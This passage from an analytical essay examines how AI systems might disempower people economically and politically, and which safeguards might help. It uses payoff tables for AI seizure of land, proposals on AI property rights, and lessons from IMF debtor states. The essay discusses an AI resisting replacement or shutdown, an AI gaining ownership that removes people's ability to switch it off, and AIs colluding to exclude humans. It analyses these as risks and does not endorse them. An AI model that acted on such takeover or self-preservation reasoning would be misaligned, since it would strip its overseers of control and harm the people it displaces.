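| First year's gain from taking everything (S) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Yearly gain from taxing (T) | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Yearly gain after taking everything (s) | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Patience needed to hold back (δ) | 0.78 | 0.98 | No value is enough |

In the last column, the AI gains more by taking everything, both immediately and in every later year. Patience then makes the outcome worse for people, because a patient AI gives more weight to what it would gain in later years from using the land itself.

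Thompson's defence against this is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI's robot services ten machines an hour and a person services one. If the robot's computing power could earn $500 an hour in research instead, servicing each machine costs the AI $50 in lost earnings, so it gains by paying a person $40 to do the job. But if computing becomes so plentiful that an extra hour costs $5, the AI can service a machine for 50 cents and will pay a person no more than that. Some trade would still be possible, but the wage might not buy food. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, warned in 2018 that people might then also be too weak to defend their property.

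Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them through a side effect, such as pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would try harder to arrange payment if the harm were greater. This is his least convincing argument, because an AI that wants nothing people have would not accept payment from them.

### The argument from law and trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the law could give both AIs and people a reason to keep the peace. Under current law, though, an AI is its owner's property. A company would prefer to replace an AI that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals with one that shares 80 per cent, and the courts and police would back its decision. An AI that wanted to achieve its own goals would therefore have a reason to resist, and people would have a reason to strike first. Threatening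 the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, since it would already expect to be shut down.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace to a fight. The payoffs are invented, and people's are listed first.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

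Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. No court could enforce a promise between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because the victims would not be left to sue. But courts could enforce millions of small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a medicine, and each side would lose all future bargains if it attacked. If trade adds 4 to each side's result when both keep the peace, each side gets 7 from peace but only 5 from attacking a peaceful opponent.

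Trade does not remove the danger completely. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so each must trust the other to stay peaceful. The AI must also gain enough from trade to prefer peace. If trade were worth 50 to people but only 1 to the AI, the AI would get 4 from peace and 5 from attacking.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on the economics of AI, argues that AIs would want stable property law for their own protection. Today's AIs will be outdated one day, and an AI that helped to rob people might be robbed next. He compares this with why societies do not confiscate the savings of everyone over 80. People could therefore live on shares and pensions after their labour had lost its value. He also thinks AIs would have less reason to harm people as people became less able to obstruct them. *Against Coercion* (2026) likewise argues that AIs would keep a contract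 with people partly for protection against one another. It proposes giving each AI inalienable ownership of the computing power it runs on, which would also take away people's right to switch it off.

### Rules that leave people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reply in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours. Nobody regards a farmer as a thief for taking his hens' eggs, and other farmers still trade with him. AIs might also inspect one another's minds for dishonesty, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted. People could not check the new AI's design, so they could not join the agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that there would be many AIs of similar strength, and if one dominated the rest, it would not need property law.

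Africa's history supports the view that strong parties can keep rules among themselves without extending them to weaker ones. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed to notify one another when they claimed new stretches of African coast. No African ruler took part. The Europeans broadly kept their agreements with one another while they took land from people whose rights they did not recognise, and seizing African land did not make a government an unreliable partner in Europe.

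This also weakens Barnett's comparison with the elderly. Confiscating people's savings at 80 would alarm 79-year-olds, because the age limit is arbitrary and a government could easily lower it. The line between people and machines is much clearer, so an outdated AI might feel safe after helping to rob people.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. They predict that the human residents would soon hold the real power, regardless of the law. The debtor states are a partial counterexample, because many kept their legal independence for decades despite being too weak to defend their borders against a serious attack. But powerful states had little to gain by annexing them, since they could get what they wanted through loans and trade. AIs that badly wanted the land under people's houses would have more to gain by taking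 it.

The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of AI. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument mainly to AIs of roughly human ability, with a wide margin either way, and accept that a much stronger AI might need nothing from people. Their argument is fairly convincing for AIs that still risk losing a fight, but Yudkowsky and Soares have the better case for AIs that run no such risk. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep people useful long after AI has overtaken them, but that depends on how scarce computing power remains.

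### Keeping property but losing control of policy

Even if AIs permanently respected people's property, they might still decide public policy. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose determine who owns what and who must pay damages, but not who writes the budget. A retired bus driver could have a safe pension and a paid-off house but no influence over whether the city had libraries.

Wealth does not reliably preserve political influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Land and energy could likewise pass to AI firms through ordinary sales. Landowners would gain from the higher prices, but their tenants would not.

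*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes a more hopeful view, arguing that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. That is possible if people mainly care about safety and comfort. It also describes a 2024 paper in which Bales distinguishes AI that dominates people from AI that "disenfranchises" them by playing the main role in deciding humanity's future. Secure property would not prevent disenfranchisement, so people who want a say in public decisions would need other protections.

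### Several suppliers and a tested way out

Thompson's model and the debtor record both support competition between suppliers as a safeguard, though in the model it only lets people choose who will skim from them. Nordic aid let Tanzania refuse the IMF's terms until the Nordic donors sided with the IMF. Similarly, a city with contracts from three AI firms would be no safer than with one if all three insisted on the same terms, so competition authorities would have to watch for agreements on terms as well as on prices.

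A city also needs to be able to leave without its services collapsing. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, staff who keep the necessary skills, and tested transition procedures. Zambia broke with the Fund but lacked the reserves to sustain its own programme, and it soon had to return. Botswana had enough reserves to choose its own cuts.

Preparation could help the city from the previous section, which saves $30 million a year by using AI, would need $90 million to return to human staff and has $40 million in reserve. Suppose it spends $6 million of the annual saving on a fallback system and regular drills, and this cuts the cost of returning from $90 million to $40 million, so that the city can afford to leave. Spread over a five-year contract, leaving would cost $32 million a year ($8 million for the return and $24 million in lost savings), compared with $48 million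 before. The fallback would protect the city much better against extreme demands than against small ones. The supplier would have to be more careful, but it could still refuse the libraries, which are worth only $12 million a year.

Drills could also give false confidence. Running the buses by hand for a week shows only that staff can cope for a week, and the drivers may be gone by the time the city needs them for a year. A council under pressure to lower taxes would be tempted to cut the $6 million, since nothing would go wrong at first.

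### Expertise and terms that people can review

Independent experts help a government recognise bad advice, and able officials helped both Botswana and Ethiopia. But in the study of 668 Fund programmes, reserves mattered more than administrative capacity. Governments can also easily lose their experts. Aid agencies in Mozambique hired away the government's best people by paying more, and AI firms could do the same to a regulator.

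Kulveit and colleagues suggest setting high standards for how well people can understand AI systems or their output, and developing AI "delegates" to argue for people's interests. A delegate could narrow the gap in knowledge much faster than training new officials would, and a city could use one to check its supplier's budget. But the delegate's builder might have its own interests, and the council would have trouble noticing. Borrowers faced a milder form of this problem when donors paid for their advisers.

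Regular reviews would let people change terms that had turned out badly. Criticism from its own evaluators led the Fund to shorten its lists of structural conditions for a time. But the board was also the judge of its own 1979 guidelines, and it relaxed them. A review clause is therefore more useful if a court or another independent body applies it. Terms could also expire unless the council voted to renew them. An expiry date on Mozambique's cashew reform would have made the Bank argue for it again.

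A contract's expiry date does not protect people who cannot manage without the contract, so lawmakers would also have to give them some way to leave it.

### Ownership and limits on AI

If people owned AI-run institutions, they could share the profits and replace the managers. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes AI-run corporations with human owners and considers the objection that this would speed up gradual disempowerment. Part of its reply is that AI will become more important to the economy anyway. It also notes that an owner has no natural reason to let an AI spend the company's assets on the AI's private goals. This is a safeguard as long as the owner can tell which goals a purchase serves.

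Small stakes bring little control, as the IMF's poorest members found. A citizen with a few shares in an AI firm might receive a useful dividend but have no more influence over the firm than those countries had over the IMF. A public fund could combine millions of stakes and vote them together, but people would then depend on whoever ran the fund. The way a government distributes ownership also matters, because it can benefit political allies, as Mozambique's privatisations benefited Frelimo's.

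Kulveit and colleagues also suggest limiting AI's influence directly, through human oversight of critical decisions, progressive taxes on AI revenue, and restrictions on what AIs may own. The ownership restrictions conflict with Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because an AI without property has little to lose by fighting. But property would also let an AI buy political influence, so lawmakers might have to accept more of one risk to reduce the other. Human-owned corporations are a possible compromise, though an AI that cannot keep what it earns may have less reason to remain peaceful.

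Kulveit and colleagues propose checking whether people are losing influence by measuring AI's share of national output, its share of major corporate decisions, and the complexity of legislation. Such figures could contradict false reassurances, as the count of Fund conditions contradicted Lagarde's. They could also measure the wrong things, as many of the donors' indicators in Mozambique did. For example, a government could report that officials had approved every AI decision without saying how many they had understood.

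Kulveit and colleagues expect the limits they propose on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to evade it, and countries that give up the economic benefits of AI may fall behind those that don't. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that success will depend on international coordination. The debtors of the 1980s never managed to form a cartel, but by then most of them had run out of other sources of money. Governments that agreed on limits before they depended on AI-run institutions would have more time to negotiate and less to lose by holding out.
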